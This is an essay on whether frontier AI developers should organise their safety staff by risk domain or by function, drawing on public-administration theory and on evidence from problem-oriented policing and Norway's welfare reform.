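# Organising AI safety teams by problem or by function at frontier developers

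## What do organising by function and organising by problem mean for AI safety work?

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They can organise their safety staff, who work to keep those models from causing serious harm, by function or by problem. Organising by function puts everyone who tests models in one team and everyone who builds safeguards in another. Organising by problem creates one team for biological weapons and another for cyberattacks. Scholars of government have debated much the same choice since at least the 1930s. Some argue that agencies built around the services they provide neglect problems that cross agency boundaries, though it is much less clear whether this is true of AI companies.

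### One danger and the work it needs

For example, a model that can explain virology to a student might also help someone make a biological weapon by getting them past steps that would otherwise defeat them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rulebook for capabilities that could lead to severe harm, tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to the wording reproduced in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the "High" level of biological and chemical capability when it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the help counts only if it goes beyond what the tools of 2021 already offered.

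Keeping a released model from giving that help takes at least six kinds of work. The first is threat modelling, which means working out who might attempt an attack, by what route, and which steps usually stop them. Capability evaluation then tests whether the model gets people past those steps, partly through red-teaming, in which staff or outside experts play the attacker and try to get dangerous help from the model. Safeguard engineers train the model to refuse, build filters that screen questions and answers, and limit who gets access. Somebody then weighs the test results against the safeguards and decides whether to release the model. After release, monitoring staff watch how people use it. If they find misuse, incident responders close accounts, repair the safeguard that failed, and perhaps withdraw the model.

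These jobs depend heavily on each other. OpenAI says in an advertisement for research engineers that it wants evaluations "grounded in real threat models". For its *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* role, it wants someone who can connect evaluation results to the question of whether the safeguards are sufficient. A third advertised role, *Data Scientist, Preparedness*, combines building mitigations with building the monitoring systems that detect trouble early.

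The company has good reason to want these connections, because one team's wrong assumption can affect the work of every team after it. Suppose the threat modellers assume that the attacker is a lone amateur. The evaluators will test for help to amateurs, the safeguard engineers will tune their filters to amateurs' questions, and the monitoring staff will still be looking for amateurs when a trained chemist turns up. Each team has done its job properly, given what the last team handed over. To correct the assumption, the people who see real use have to get word back to the threat modellers through several other teams.

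Other dangers need the same sequence, sometimes quickly. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* describes a few days of internal tests on Astra, then an upcoming model. Based on the tests and expert assessments, the company concluded overnight that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, a judgement its framework requires it to take seriously.

### Rows, columns and the designs between them

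A risk domain is a class of harm that a developer tracks separately. In a table with risk domains as rows and kinds of work as columns, each cell is a job that somebody has to do.

| Risk domain | Threat modelling | Capability evaluation | Safeguards | Release decision | Monitoring | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical misuse | Which steps defeat a novice today? | Does the model get a novice past them? | Refusals, filters on dangerous biology | Is the remaining help small enough? | Watch for users piecing together a weapon | Close accounts, alert authorities |
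| Cyberattack | Which attacks become cheap? | Can the model break into a defended network? | Limits on attack code, vetted access for defenders | Will defenders benefit before attackers do? | Watch for automated intrusions | Cut off access, warn victims |
| AI self-improvement | How could AI research outrun human control? | Can the model do a research engineer's job? | Security for the model, limits on its permissions | May the company use it internally? | Watch what AI agents do inside the company | Stop the agents, trace what they changed |

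A function is one of the columns, a kind of work done by specialists. A developer organised by function groups its staff by column, so one evaluation team tests for biology, hacking and everything else. A developer organised by problem groups them by row. Its biology unit has its own threat modellers, evaluators and safeguard engineers, and the whole unit is answerable for reducing one defined harm. Biologists who write evaluations and pass them on, without being answerable for reducing the harm, are a specialised evaluation team, even if the developer calls them a biology unit.

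OpenAI has organised this work both by function and by problem. In April 2025 a spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that teams for capabilities, evaluations and safety mitigations now shared the preparedness work, which is a division by function. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reported that by August 2026 the company had divided the work by problem, with separate leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for self-improvement.

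In a matrix organisation, staff report to two managers. Someone who tests models for biological risk answers to the head of evaluation, who cares whether the tests are sound, and to the head of the biology unit, who cares whether the danger is shrinking. The management scholar Mintzberg describes an example in *The Structuring of Organizations*: in NASA's weather satellite programme, project leaders and heads of technical departments shared formal authority over the same people. He estimates that a matrix roughly doubles the number of managers, and he repeats a list of its common problems: conflict, stress, an unstable balance of power, and a lot of time in meetings.

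Embedded safety staff fall outside the table because a company places them inside the teams that build models or products. There they do the work described in one or more of its cells, alongside the engineers whose work they are checking. Mintzberg's equivalent is the accountant who reports directly to a factory manager.

Any of these designs can produce silos, which are units that manage their own tasks and measures but don't share information or responsibility beyond their boundaries. Mintzberg explains that people in a unit share a manager, a budget, performance measures and often a room, so they coordinate well with each other and worse with everybody else. The choice of design partly determines where these boundaries fall. When functional teams become silos, a warning about biology can get lost between testing and safeguards, while a siloed cyber unit in a company organised by problem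 can spend months on a monitoring tool that the biology unit already has.

The functions in the columns are fairly stable, but the risks in the rows depend on how a company divides them. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* gives five criteria for tracking a risk separately: it should be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Even so, the company's lists differ. Its original 2023 framework, as Obsolete describes it, covered persuasion, model autonomy, cybersecurity and weapons. The three tracked categories in the revised version leave out persuasion. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, includes harmful manipulation and loss of control. For a functional organisation, adding a category is mostly an administrative change, since the evaluation team can add another test. In a company organised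 by problem, however, a risk missing from the list may have no team working on it.

### Gulick's four ways to divide work

Luther Gulick, an American expert on public administration, supplied the standard vocabulary for this choice. In "Notes on the Theory of Organization" (1937) he listed four ways to divide work: by purpose, by process, by the persons or things the work concerns, and by place. A city divides by purpose if it puts everyone who works on its water supply into one department, and by process if it puts all its engineers into one department, whatever they are building. A bureau for veterans or for forests is an example of dividing by persons or things, and district offices are an example of dividing by place.

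Organising safety teams by function matches Gulick's division by process almost exactly. He wrote of gathering those "making use of a given special skill or technology", and evaluation is such a skill. Organising by problem fits division by purpose more loosely, because Gulick defined purpose in terms of people who together "render a particular service". A team can provide a service, such as excellent evaluations for everyone who asks, while nobody is responsible for a problem, such as reducing the number of people who get help with pathogens. The other two bases matter less here, but a developer would be using them if it kept separate safety teams for its business customers and its teenage users, or for its offices in London and San Francisco.

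AI companies have also divided safety work by model generation, or by how far off the danger is. According to Techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), OpenAI had three groups in December 2023: Safety Systems worked on deploying advanced models safely, Preparedness assessed the safety of foundation models (the large general models that products run on), and Superalignment worked on AI that surpasses human intelligence. These descriptions overlap, but the groups run roughly in order from present products to future systems.

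Dividing work by time can cause conflict between teams. Mintzberg recounts a study of British coal mines where each shift handled a different phase of getting the coal out, and the shifts quarrelled. Relations were much better when a group with members on every shift took responsibility for the whole cycle. A developer whose evaluators finish on release day and hand over to a monitoring team is dividing work in a similar way to the shifts that quarrelled.

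In *The Proverbs of Administration*, the political scientist Simon (1946) attacked Gulick's categories, arguing that purpose and process are the same thing described at different levels. A typist moves her fingers to type, types to produce a letter, and produces the letter to answer an inquiry, so writing the letter is both the purpose of typing and the process for answering the inquiry. A health department can likewise be seen as a purpose organisation that cares for the community's health or as a process organisation that applies the medical arts. The objection also applies to AI safety, since an evaluation team can describe itself as the unit for the problem of undetected dangerous capabilities.

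Mintzberg suggests defining purpose in terms of the whole organisation and the people it serves, ignoring intermediate steps. By that standard, the purpose of safety work is to reduce harm in the world. A test result is an intermediate step, so the evaluation team is functional however it describes itself. Simon allowed that one can speak of a process bureau within a particular department. He also noted that a department can recover some of what it loses by dividing its own staff differently one level down. A biology unit, for example, might contain a small evaluation team. "Functional" and "problem-focused" therefore describe the division at a given level, here the top level of the safety organisation. Georgiou's *A Blast at the Past* examines Simon's critique argument by argument and finds much of it flawed and misleading.

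Organising by problem and organising by function are both ways to specialise, so the choice is not between specialists and generalists. Simon illustrates this with public nurses. A city can assign each nurse to a district, to do all the nursing there, or it can have separate nurses for school examinations, home visits and tuberculosis. Nurses specialise under both plans, whether they get to know the families in a district or a disease such as tuberculosis. Similarly, an evaluator who moves into a biology unit loses some contact with other evaluators but learns a good deal about biology.

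### Who sits together and who reports to whom

Reorganisations often change both how a company groups its staff and whom the resulting teams report to, but either can change without the other. A biology unit or an evaluation team can report to a head of safety or to the executive in charge of shipping models. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president in July 2026. That merger changed the reporting line, but it does not by itself show an outsider whether the staff below were grouped by problem or by function.

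The reporting line determines whose judgement prevails in a dispute. Simon imagines a city training officer who supervises the police department's training officer on matters of training only. If the two disagree with the police chief, the chief's knowledge of police work settles the matter, and knowledge about training gets "subordinated or ignored". An embedded safety specialist who reports to a product manager is in a similar position. The reporting line therefore affects independence, the ability of safety staff to report findings and object without depending on those who gain from a release. Independence can be strong or weak whether teams are organised by function or by problem.

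Even a complete chart of teams and managers doesn't show who may decide what. Simon wanted descriptions of organisations to record which decisions each person makes and the influences on them. In the table, the release decision matters most here because it requires a decision right, meaning recognised authority to make a particular decision, more than a specialist skill. A company may leave that decision with one person or group however it organises the other work in the table. OpenAI did so in 2025, when it spread preparedness work over several teams and consolidated governance in one committee, the Safety Advisory Group. If a company moved to problem-focused units and at the same time gave their heads the power to delay a release, any improvement that followed might have nothing to do with the new grouping.

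### The claim and what would count as doing better

The claim to test is that a frontier developer would perform better if it grouped its safety staff by problem than if it grouped them by function, with the same staff, budget and reporting lines in both cases. Simon found in 1946 that writers on administration had produced no data to show that any way of dividing an organisation was superior, and he mocked their "rather mystical faith in the potency of bureau-shuffling". Anyone who makes the claim about AI companies has to define "perform better".

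Harm prevented is the most important measure but the hardest to use, because catastrophes are rare and a prevented attack leaves no record of who stopped it. Near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, are more common and may have to serve as a substitute. Gaps found are easier to count. These are dangers that no team was covering, or safeguards that failed in testing before an outsider could break them. However, a high count can mean either that the team is vigilant or that the system has many weaknesses. Speed of response, the time from the first warning to an effective action, is perhaps the least ambiguous measure, provided that somebody recorded when the first warning came.

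Organising by problem can also cost more. Mintzberg borrows an example in which two projects each need an electronics engineer and an electromechanical engineer half-time. If the engineers work in functional departments, two specialists can serve both projects. If each project has its own staff, the company must hire either two engineers who cover both fields less expertly or four specialists who are idle half the time. Biology and cyber units that each need a monitoring expert and a filter expert half-time face the same choice.

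The choice of design also affects how easy it is to see performance. Mintzberg observes that when sales fall in a company with functional departments, marketing and manufacturing blame each other, whereas a unit that handles everything for one market has its own results. Similarly, a biology unit would have a record that outsiders could inspect, while a functional organisation's record on biology is spread across six teams. Problem-focused units could therefore look better or worse only because their performance is easier to measure.

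## What is the public-administration case for organising around problems?

The case for organising around problems starts from the complaint that public agencies pay more attention to how they run than to what they achieve. In *Improving Policing*, Herman Goldstein (1979) wrote that American police forces suffered from a "means over ends" syndrome, putting great effort into staffing, equipment and management and much less into finding out whether this work reduced robberies or burglaries. He opened with a newspaper story about an English bus service whose drivers sped past queues of up to thirty people. Officials explained that drivers couldn't keep to the timetable if they had to stop for passengers.

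### Police forces and the problems people call about

In one of Goldstein's examples, a speaker at a conference described a sixteen-week experiment in which police officers posed as easy victims to catch street robbers. The speaker thought it had gone well because the public enjoyed the disguises and the unit's morale rose. Its effect on robbery was unclear, but the officers judged that more than half of the 216 people they arrested for robbery would not have committed one without the temptation, which would mean the experiment caused more than a hundred extra robberies.

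Police forces had also spent heavily on reaching callers faster. A study in Kansas City then found that response time made a negligible difference to how well the police dealt with crime, mainly because people waited so long before calling. The police had become faster, but response times didn't show whether there was less crime.

Goldstein saw some value in good management. When earlier reformers took up policing, most forces were disorganised and many were corrupt, so they had to be put in order first. But he objected that the well-run forces stopped there. Some departments had adopted nearly every recommended reform, yet the places they policed apparently had the same problems as everywhere else. He admitted that such comparisons are hard to make precisely.

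He wanted police planners to do something closer to product research, starting with much narrower definitions of the problems. "Arson", for example, covers fires that teenagers set as vandalism, fires set to destroy evidence, and fires that owners set to collect insurance. A response that works for one of these may do nothing about the others. Broad headings can also hide a problem entirely. On one holiday weekend, the police in Madison, Wisconsin, handled just over 1,000 calls, of which 118 were about noise, which forces typically file under headings like "miscellaneous".

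After defining a problem, the police have to research it, including what their own officers currently do about it. Goldstein expected this to be awkward, because senior officers are often too far from the street to know and patrol officers are reluctant to tell outsiders how much their methods vary. A researcher therefore has to go out with patrol officers for a while. The police then look for alternatives to arrest, such as exact fares on buses or building codes that require better locks. Goldstein was wary of the popular alternative of referring people to a health or social agency. He thought referral could easily become an end in itself, with the police counting referrals and nobody checking whether the person's problem had eased.

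Police forces in Baltimore County and Newport News tested the approach in the 1980s. Cordner and Biebel's *Problem-Oriented Policing in Practice* lists its steps as scanning, analysis, response and assessment, now known by the acronym SARA. Goldstein's example of a well-defined problem shows how the steps might work: teenagers are snatching purses from elderly women who wait for buses downtown in the early evening. In scanning, the police notice that these thefts recur and belong together. In analysis, they find out which stops and hours are worst and what makes the thefts easy there. The response might be better lighting or a different bus stop. In assessment, the police check whether thefts have fallen, and return to the analysis if they haven't.

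Goldstein wanted changes in organisation and staffing only where the response to a problem called for them, and he described problem-oriented policing as a way of thinking that no single decision or memorandum could introduce. Some problems did lead to new units. Drug sellers moved easily between jurisdictions, for example, so forces in many metropolitan areas pooled their staff in special investigative units. But Goldstein thought the police already spent too much time on their organisation, which complicates citing him in favour of reorganisation. *Problem-Oriented Policing*, a review of the first twenty years from the US Justice Department's COPS Office, similarly describes the approach as drawing police away from their "traditional preoccupation with creating an efficient organization". Goldstein (2003) also reported that people had applied the name to many initiatives that bore little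 relation to the original idea.

### Fitting the tool to the harm

Malcolm Sparrow, a mathematician who spent ten years in the British police before moving to Harvard, took a similar argument to regulators in *The Regulatory Craft*, with the slogan "pick important problems and fix them". *The Character of Harms* (2008) extended it to anyone whose job is to reduce a harm, including charities and companies. Sparrow distinguishes work organised by function, work organised as a routine process for handling many cases, and work organised around a particular concentration of risk. Agencies need all three, but he thinks they find the last extraordinarily difficult, and that many which manage it once have no place for it in their normal operations.

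Part of the difficulty is where people start. In *The Character of Harms*, Sparrow describes managers who begin with the tools their agency already knows how to use, then look for important environmental problems those tools might help with. He would rather start with the problem and design the intervention to fit.

His baby-walker case shows the difference. In the early 1990s, American emergency departments treated roughly 25,000 injuries a year involving baby-walkers, the wheeled frames that hold up infants who can't yet walk. The worry was that infants were rolling down stairs in them. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission accepted that it could not justify a complete ban, so it worked on a revised voluntary standard for manufacturers. The new designs limited the directions in which a walker could roll and made it less likely to tip over if it stopped with a wheel over the edge of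 a step. By 2005, annual injuries had fallen by almost 90 percent, to 2,600.

A regulator focused mainly on enforcement might well have given up once a ban was out of reach. According to Sparrow, the commission succeeded because it looked closely at how the accidents happened. The case would be stronger if the figures included a comparison, because two totals more than ten years apart can't separate the effect of the standard from, say, a fall in the number of families buying walkers. Sparrow also chose the case for a list of successes, which can't show how often the same method fails.

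The size of the problem matters. Sparrow compares a harm to a knot, which has to be studied before anyone pulls on it. The problems that regulators have solved are larger than a single accident and smaller than a whole class of harm, such as air pollution or corruption. By this standard, the risk domains that frontier developers track are too broad. "Biological and chemical misuse" is a class of harm, much as "arson" is for the police. A biology unit would still have to find the particular routes by which people get dangerous help, and it could fail to do so and settle into a routine like any other team.

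### How a harm slips between units

The warning about silos is meant to explain why capable units can together miss something important. For example, if a gang is smuggling goods through a port, customs, the police and the tax office might each deal with part of the problem.

The case begins with how each unit shows that it is doing its job. *The Character of Harms* explains that functional work produces convenient numbers, such as how many arrests the police made or how many containers customs searched. Officials like these numbers to be large and preferably to rise every year. Dividing them by the number of employees gives a measure of productivity. Customs can therefore do very well by these measures while the amount of smuggling stays the same.

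Nobody is answerable for that amount, and it is rarely in any one unit's interest to volunteer. Urban (2018) notes in *Abandoning Silos*, a study of Canadian and foreign governments, that the benefits of working together are often spread across several departments while one department bears the cost. Funding makes this worse. If the government gives the budget for a joint project to a lead department, that department tends to take over and the others lose interest. If it shares the budget, the departments often divide the money and carry on separately. Goldstein saw a similar problem on a smaller scale in policing. Children opened fire hydrants on hot nights because the public pools were closed. The police passed reports to the responsible service, but few forces thought it their job to press for a change in policy.

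Information then stays within each department. The tax office may know that a haulage firm's accounts make no sense, and the police may know who owns the firm. Urban lists the usual obstacles to combining such information: incompatible data formats, old computer systems, and privacy rules that officials sometimes think are stricter than they are. Performance assessments also tend to give little credit for work across departments, so an official who spends a week helping the police has less work that counts towards their assessment.

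Finally the gang switches from containers to small boats, which no unit is checking. The switch doesn't appear in any unit's figures, because each unit counts only what it does in the places it already checks. A harm can go undetected in the same way even when nobody is trying to hide it. Sparrow (2012) writes that the public wants agencies that can organise themselves around a new risk, "rather than being locked into patterns of practice" that suited the risks of a decade earlier. He asks how executives can deal with harms that don't line up with any part of the organisation.

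The same could happen at a frontier developer. If the evaluation team counts the tests it completes and the safeguards team counts the requests it blocks, neither number will look any worse when misuse moves to a product that neither team covers.

I find each step believable, but the evidence for the whole argument is fairly thin. Urban drew on focus groups and a workshop with a few dozen public servants in Ontario, along with interviews and three foreign success stories. These are good evidence of what officials find frustrating, but not of how often silos lead to serious harm or whether another structure would have done better. Urban also grants that governments have "many good reasons" for their present structure.

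Any design can produce silos, so the chain also doesn't depend on the units being organised by function. A unit that is answerable for smuggling does fix the second step, because somebody now has to explain why smuggling hasn't fallen. But it may still keep information from the unit for money laundering. One of Urban's remedies even strengthened a functional grouping in order to weaken silos. Britain recognised professional specialisms across its civil service so that people with the same skill could form networks across departments.

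### Capabilities before organisation charts

More recent work has moved away from how staff are divided into units. Mayne, de Jong and Fernandez-Monge (2020), in *State Capabilities for Problem-Oriented Governance*, argue that governments need three capabilities to work on problems. Reflective-improvement capability is the ability to think through a problem, act, and change course based on the results. Collaborative capability is the ability to find the right partners, inside and outside the organisation, and work well with them. Data-analytic capability is the ability to gather useful information and learn from it.

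*Tackling Big, Thorny Problems* (de Jong, Mayne and Fernandez-Monge Cortazar, 2024), a later guide for city officials, describes how to recognise each capability. An organisation with collaborative capability pools resources, and its partnerships don't depend on particular people getting along. In an organisation with strong data-analytic capability, staff at every level regularly discuss data in meetings. An organisation with reflective capability has an explicit theory of how its actions are supposed to produce results, and a process for changing those actions. Weakness in one capability damages the others, because people who share little and analyse badly will also draw the wrong lessons from experience.

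Mayne and colleagues give the example of South Korea, which controlled its first wave of COVID-19 without shutting down the country. After an outbreak of another coronavirus, MERS, in 2015, the government had set up task forces to practise a joint response and created the legal basis for contact tracing and sharing patient data. The example fits their framework, but South Korea also differed in many other ways from the countries that did worse. The framework is conceptual and drawn from existing research, and they present it partly as a basis for future empirical work.

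De Jong and colleagues ask how officials can become better problem-solvers without redrawing the organisation chart for each new problem. Sparrow likewise wants agencies to organise flexibly around the important risks of the day without repeated "debilitating reorganizations", and he calls functional expertise critical even though it often conflicts with this approach. Sparrow (2020), in *Fundamentals of Regulatory Design*, adds that agencies seldom get the chance to redesign themselves except after a scandal, a crisis or a change in funding.

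However, capabilities and structure partly overlap. De Jong and colleagues list joint groups' ability to make their own decisions as one sign of collaborative capability. Somebody has to give the groups that right, usually by taking it from an existing manager. An organisation that leaves every team where it is could therefore still have to settle difficult questions about authority.

The most detailed account of how these capabilities arise is *Making Problem-Driven Governance Possible* (Andrews and Samji, 2026), a Harvard working paper that revisits two workshops the World Bank arranged in Mozambique in 2009. By then Mozambique had spent more than a decade reforming its public finances, with new laws and an electronic system for managing government money, and international assessments were good. World Bank staff suspected that the system worked less well in practice, but instead of writing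 a critical report, they asked Andrews to help officials examine it for themselves.

The first workshop brought together senior officials from the Ministry of Finance, many of whom had designed or championed the reforms. The facilitators showed them a diagnosis of weak points and asked whether these were real problems, without recommending any solution. Some officials accepted the concerns, while others defended the reforms and disputed the evidence, but they agreed to hold a wider discussion.

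For the second workshop the organisers invited provincial and district officials and staff from other ministries, few of whom normally took part in discussions of reform. Everyone scored the system anonymously. Officials at the centre in effect gave it an "A", and those who had to use it gave it a "C+". When the group discussed why, district officials described unreliable electricity and poor connections, which often kept them from using the electronic system at all. Others pointed to staff turnover and a lack of training. Afterwards one reform unit began an internal audit of actual transactions in the system. Until then, officials had assumed that because the procedures existed, people were following them.

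Andrews and Samji stress that the same staff began to look across organisational boundaries without any change to the structure. This partly supports the view that people can find a hidden problem without regrouping. But the results were modest. Most of the larger reforms continued as before, many of the problems persisted, and nobody made the new contacts between central and local officials permanent. One could argue that the effort faded because there was no lasting unit to carry it on.

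From this case the paper derives seven "building blocks" and suggests that they multiply:

Capability = KH × KW × M × A × I × R × T

KH is knowing how to investigate a problem, KW is knowing what the problem is, M is motivation, and A is authorisation to change things. I is the ability to work across institutions, R is the ability to use existing resources differently, and T is the ability to manage time. The terms are multiplied because a zero in any of them makes the product zero, so well-informed and motivated staff achieve nothing if they lack authorisation.

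Andrews and Samji also say that the weakest block determines how much capability there is, which is slightly different from saying that the blocks multiply. Suppose six blocks score 0.9 out of 1 and authorisation scores 0.1. If the blocks multiply, capability is about 0.05, and raising any block's score by 10 percent raises capability by 10 percent. If the weakest block alone sets the limit, capability is 0.1 and only more authorisation would help. The Mozambican case doesn't show which claim is right, or whether a missing block is fatal, because the analysis found all seven present throughout and nobody measured them on a numerical scale. Andrews facilitated the workshops and later coded the record alone, and the reported agreement of over 90 percent is between two rounds of coding by the same person. The authors acknowledge most of these limits and describe the study as interpretation rather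 than evaluation.

### Competing principles and disputed problems

Herbert Simon's 1946 attack on the principles of administration still applies to arguments for problem-focused units. He compared those principles to proverbs, which tend to come in contradictory pairs, such as "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost". Gulick's four ways to divide work compete with each other, and an organisation that uses one at a given level gives up the advantages of the other three there.

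In his best illustration, two imaginary consultants make recommendations about children's health. The first, advising the health department, finds that it has no control over health work in schools, which is badly coordinated with the rest of public health, and recommends that the school board hand that work over. The second, advising the school board, finds that the board has hardly any control over child health, which is badly coordinated with the rest of children's development, and recommends that the board take all of it. Both consultants have found a real silo, but following either recommendation would replace it with another.

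The complaint that a problem falls between units therefore can't justify a particular regrouping by itself, since a similar complaint will be possible afterwards. Simon also asked how moving a unit would change its work. He considered a British argument that a ministry of agriculture would teach the best farming by old methods, while a ministry of education would teach outdated farming by the latest methods. He thought this was absurd, because he saw no reason why the same well-qualified people running the bureau would teach differently under a different ministry.

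I think the later writers have a reasonable answer. On the account of silos, location could matter because moving people changes what their managers count, what they are answerable for, and whom they hear from. But if the benefit comes from changing measures and responsibilities, an organisation could change those directly and leave everyone where they are, which would be less disruptive. Estonia did something like this with information. According to Urban, a 2007 law stopped government bodies from creating databases that duplicated information held elsewhere in government, which forced them to share what they had without merging any departments.

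Simon still saw the old principles as considerations to weigh against each other, as an architect weighs closet space against a larger living room. Goldstein and Sparrow can accept most of that, because their central demand is that agencies check whether the harm has fallen, which they can do under several structures. The further claim that grouping staff by problem is the best way to meet that demand needs evidence about particular conditions.

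Deciding what the problem is can be just as hard. Simon asked whether fire protection is a single purpose, a part of public safety, or a combination of preventing fires and fighting them, and concluded that the answer depends largely on language. A focused, well-intentioned programme can do harm if it has the wrong idea of the problem, and the victims may be the first to notice. Goldstein recounts that New York's police once trained officers to mediate in domestic disturbances, but apparently failed to separate ordinary quarrels from cases in which husbands repeatedly beat their wives. Some of the wives sued, and in a 1978 settlement the city agreed that officers would not try to reconcile a couple when a felony had taken place. Goldstein used the case to argue for finer definitions of problems.

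Careful analysis won't always settle such disputes. *The Character of Harms* points out that one harm may affect several groups of victims in different ways; they may reasonably want different things done. Goldstein would involve the community and seek approval from elected officials, but someone must still decide when they disagree.

Problems also change, shrink, or turn out to matter less than new ones. Sparrow warns that agencies find it easy to open projects but very hard to close them, and can be overwhelmed by half-finished work. Permanent units would probably make this worse, because the staff of a unit named after a danger have jobs and a budget that depend on that danger staying important. A team of evaluators can more easily move to a new danger when an old one fades.

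## Did public bodies reorganised around problems perform better?

Most of the outcome evidence comes from policing. *Problem-oriented policing for reducing crime and disorder* (Hinkle, Weisburd and colleagues, 2020) combined 34 studies from the United States, Britain and Canada. In each study, police roughly followed the SARA steps for some places or people and gave a control group standard policing. The SARA group did better in 31 of the 34 studies, although only 13 of those results were statistically significant.

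### How much crime fell

Hinkle and colleagues put the average reduction in crime and disorder at 33.8 percent, which is easy to misread. Suppose burglaries fall from 100 to 60 in an area with the programme and from 100 to 80 in the control area. They would divide 80 by 60, get 1.33, and report a 33 percent reduction. Most readers would expect the figure to be 25 percent, because 60 is 25 percent less than 80.

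Their averages are logarithms of such ratios. The overall average is 0.291. The published 33.8 percent is e^0.291 − 1, and the ordinary reduction is 1 − e^−0.291, or 25.2 percent. The last column of the table converts the other results in the same way.

| Studies | Average log ratio | Reduction as published | Reduction relative to the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 33 with usable ratios | 0.291 | 33.8% | 25.2% |
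| 24 quasi-experiments | 0.377 | 45.8% | 31.4% |
| 9 randomised experiments | 0.089 | 9.3% | 8.5% |
| 13 entries for a policing award | 0.580 | 78.6% | 44.0% |
| 20 scholarly and research publications | 0.166 | 18.1% | 15.3% |
| All, with a correction for missing studies | 0.132 | 14.1% | 12.4% |

The randomised experiments deserve the most weight. A lottery decides which places get the programme, so on average the two groups start out alike. In a quasi-experiment the evaluator has to choose a comparison group, and ten of the 25 in the review used the rest of the city or population. Police also tend to start projects where crime has recently been high, and crime there might have fallen anyway. In Glendale, Arizona, police picked convenience stores with a lot of crime. Calls from those stores fell by 42 percent, but calls from similar stores outside the project also fell, by 31 percent.

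Police departments wrote the award entries, and a department is unlikely to enter a project that failed. To correct for unpublished studies, Hinkle and colleagues used a method called trim and fill. Small studies vary a lot by chance, so a complete collection should include small studies with poor results as well as good ones. Few here had poor results, so the procedure added eleven hypothetical studies to balance the collection.

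An effect of around 10 percent therefore seems a safer guess than 25 percent. The estimate still depends on which crimes one counts, because several experiments measured more than one type. Across the randomised experiments, the average effect ranges from zero, using the least favourable result from each, to 21 percent, using the most favourable.

The effects on property crime and disorder were clearer than the effect on violent crime, which was not statistically significant. Keenan, Mallion and colleagues (2025), in a technical report for the Youth Endowment Fund, a British charity, found a 24 percent reduction in violence across eleven studies of projects relevant to young people. They rate their confidence in the evidence as moderate. The two reviews include some of the same studies. The police studies rarely followed crime for more than a year, so they can't show whether solving a problem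 has the lasting effect Goldstein hoped for.

### What the police studies compared

These results don't show that a police force should reorganise. Hinkle and colleagues chose studies in which the police had followed the steps, regardless of who did the work or whom they reported to. *Updated protocol* (Weisburd, Hinkle and Telep, 2019), the plan for the review, describes problem-oriented policing as "a process rather than a specific intervention". To test the effect of structure, researchers would need to compare forces that moved officers into problem-focused units with forces that did not, while both used the same method.

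The effect of problem-solving is hard to separate from the effect of extra police attention. In one experiment in Jersey City, New Jersey, officers tried problem-solving at twelve violent places, and crime fell relative to the control places. But only those twelve places got focused police attention, and more frequent police visits alone might have had much the same effect.

A second experiment in Jersey City dealt with street drug markets and came closer to isolating the method's effect, because similar numbers of narcotics detectives worked in both groups of places. In the control group, detectives chose targets ad hoc and made arrests. In the second group, they analysed each market first, cracked down on it, worked with landlords and local regulators, and kept watch for up to a week afterwards. Calls about disorder rose less in the second group than in the control group, but the method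 had no effect on calls about violence or property crime.

*Disorder policing to reduce crime* (Braga, 2024) reviewed 59 tests of policing aimed at disorder and found the largest effects where the police worked with the community or solved particular problems. This too is evidence about police methods rather than how departments are organised, since a patrol division can solve problems and a specialist unit can rely on arrests.

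Very little research compares specialist units with adoption across a whole force. Hinkle, Weisburd and colleagues reanalysed their data in *When is problem-oriented policing most effective?* (2024) and found preliminary signs that effects were larger where more of the agency and more outside partners took part. This is slight evidence against leaving the work to a separate unit, but forces that involve more of their staff may also have more committed chiefs or easier problems.

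Individual studies found mixed results. In Philadelphia, commanders drew officers from patrol and expected them to solve problems in whatever time they had left. Violent crime didn't fall relative to the control areas, but officers at nearly half the sites had focused on other kinds of crime, which the evaluators didn't measure. Minneapolis had a dedicated unit for addresses that produced many calls to the police. Calls from homes fell by about 6 percent, compared with almost no change in the control group, while calls from businesses showed no difference. The unit probably had too many addresses to handle, and its effect weakened in the second half of the year. In Atlanta, officers didn't regard problem-solving as real police work, and the project was understaffed throughout.

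These cases suggest that problem-solving requires protected time and supportive managers. A separate unit is one way to provide them, but a police chief could also do so within the patrol division.

Holding a unit responsible for a harm also tempts it to change how the harm is counted. In one small American city, the police stopped answering calls about thefts under $500 at a Walmart store, and the store began using a new reporting system. Recorded thefts in that range fell by 45 percent, but the evaluators warned that this might reflect fewer reports rather than fewer thefts. An AI developer's biology unit could have the same problem if it designed the monitoring that counts misuse and its managers judged it by that count.

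### Norway merges its welfare agencies

In 2006, Norway merged its employment and social insurance agencies. Before then, somebody who was ill, unemployed and short of money might have to deal with both, plus a third agency for social assistance. As *Challenges and effects of administrative reform* explains, social assistance remained a municipal responsibility, so the new agency worked with the municipalities through joint local offices.

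The offices, known as NAV, followed the principle of "one door for all". A generalist caseworker was meant to coordinate each person's help and get them back to work sooner. This is fairly close to organising by problem, since one organisation whose main aim was to move people from benefits into work replaced three built around their services.

The offices opened in stages. The first 25 opened in October 2006, and there were 457 by 2011. Economists could therefore compare people in municipalities that already had an office with people in municipalities that didn't have one yet. If employment in the two groups had been moving in parallel, a gap that appeared after only one group got an office was probably caused by the office. A recession that hit both groups equally would not create such a gap.

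Aakvik, Monstad and Holmås (2014), in *Evaluating the Effect of a National Labour and Welfare Administration Reform*, matched the opening of local offices to individual records of employment and benefits. They found that the reform didn't get people back to work faster, either in the year an office opened or in the years just after. They suggest several reasons:

- Most users still needed a caseworker with specialist knowledge.
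- The government had planned the computer systems badly, and staff needed a lot of training.
- The financial crisis of 2008 brought in many more users.
- New specialist teams took capable staff away from the local offices in the same year.

The last of these is a reminder that one reorganisation can disturb another. But the study doesn't show how much each reason mattered.

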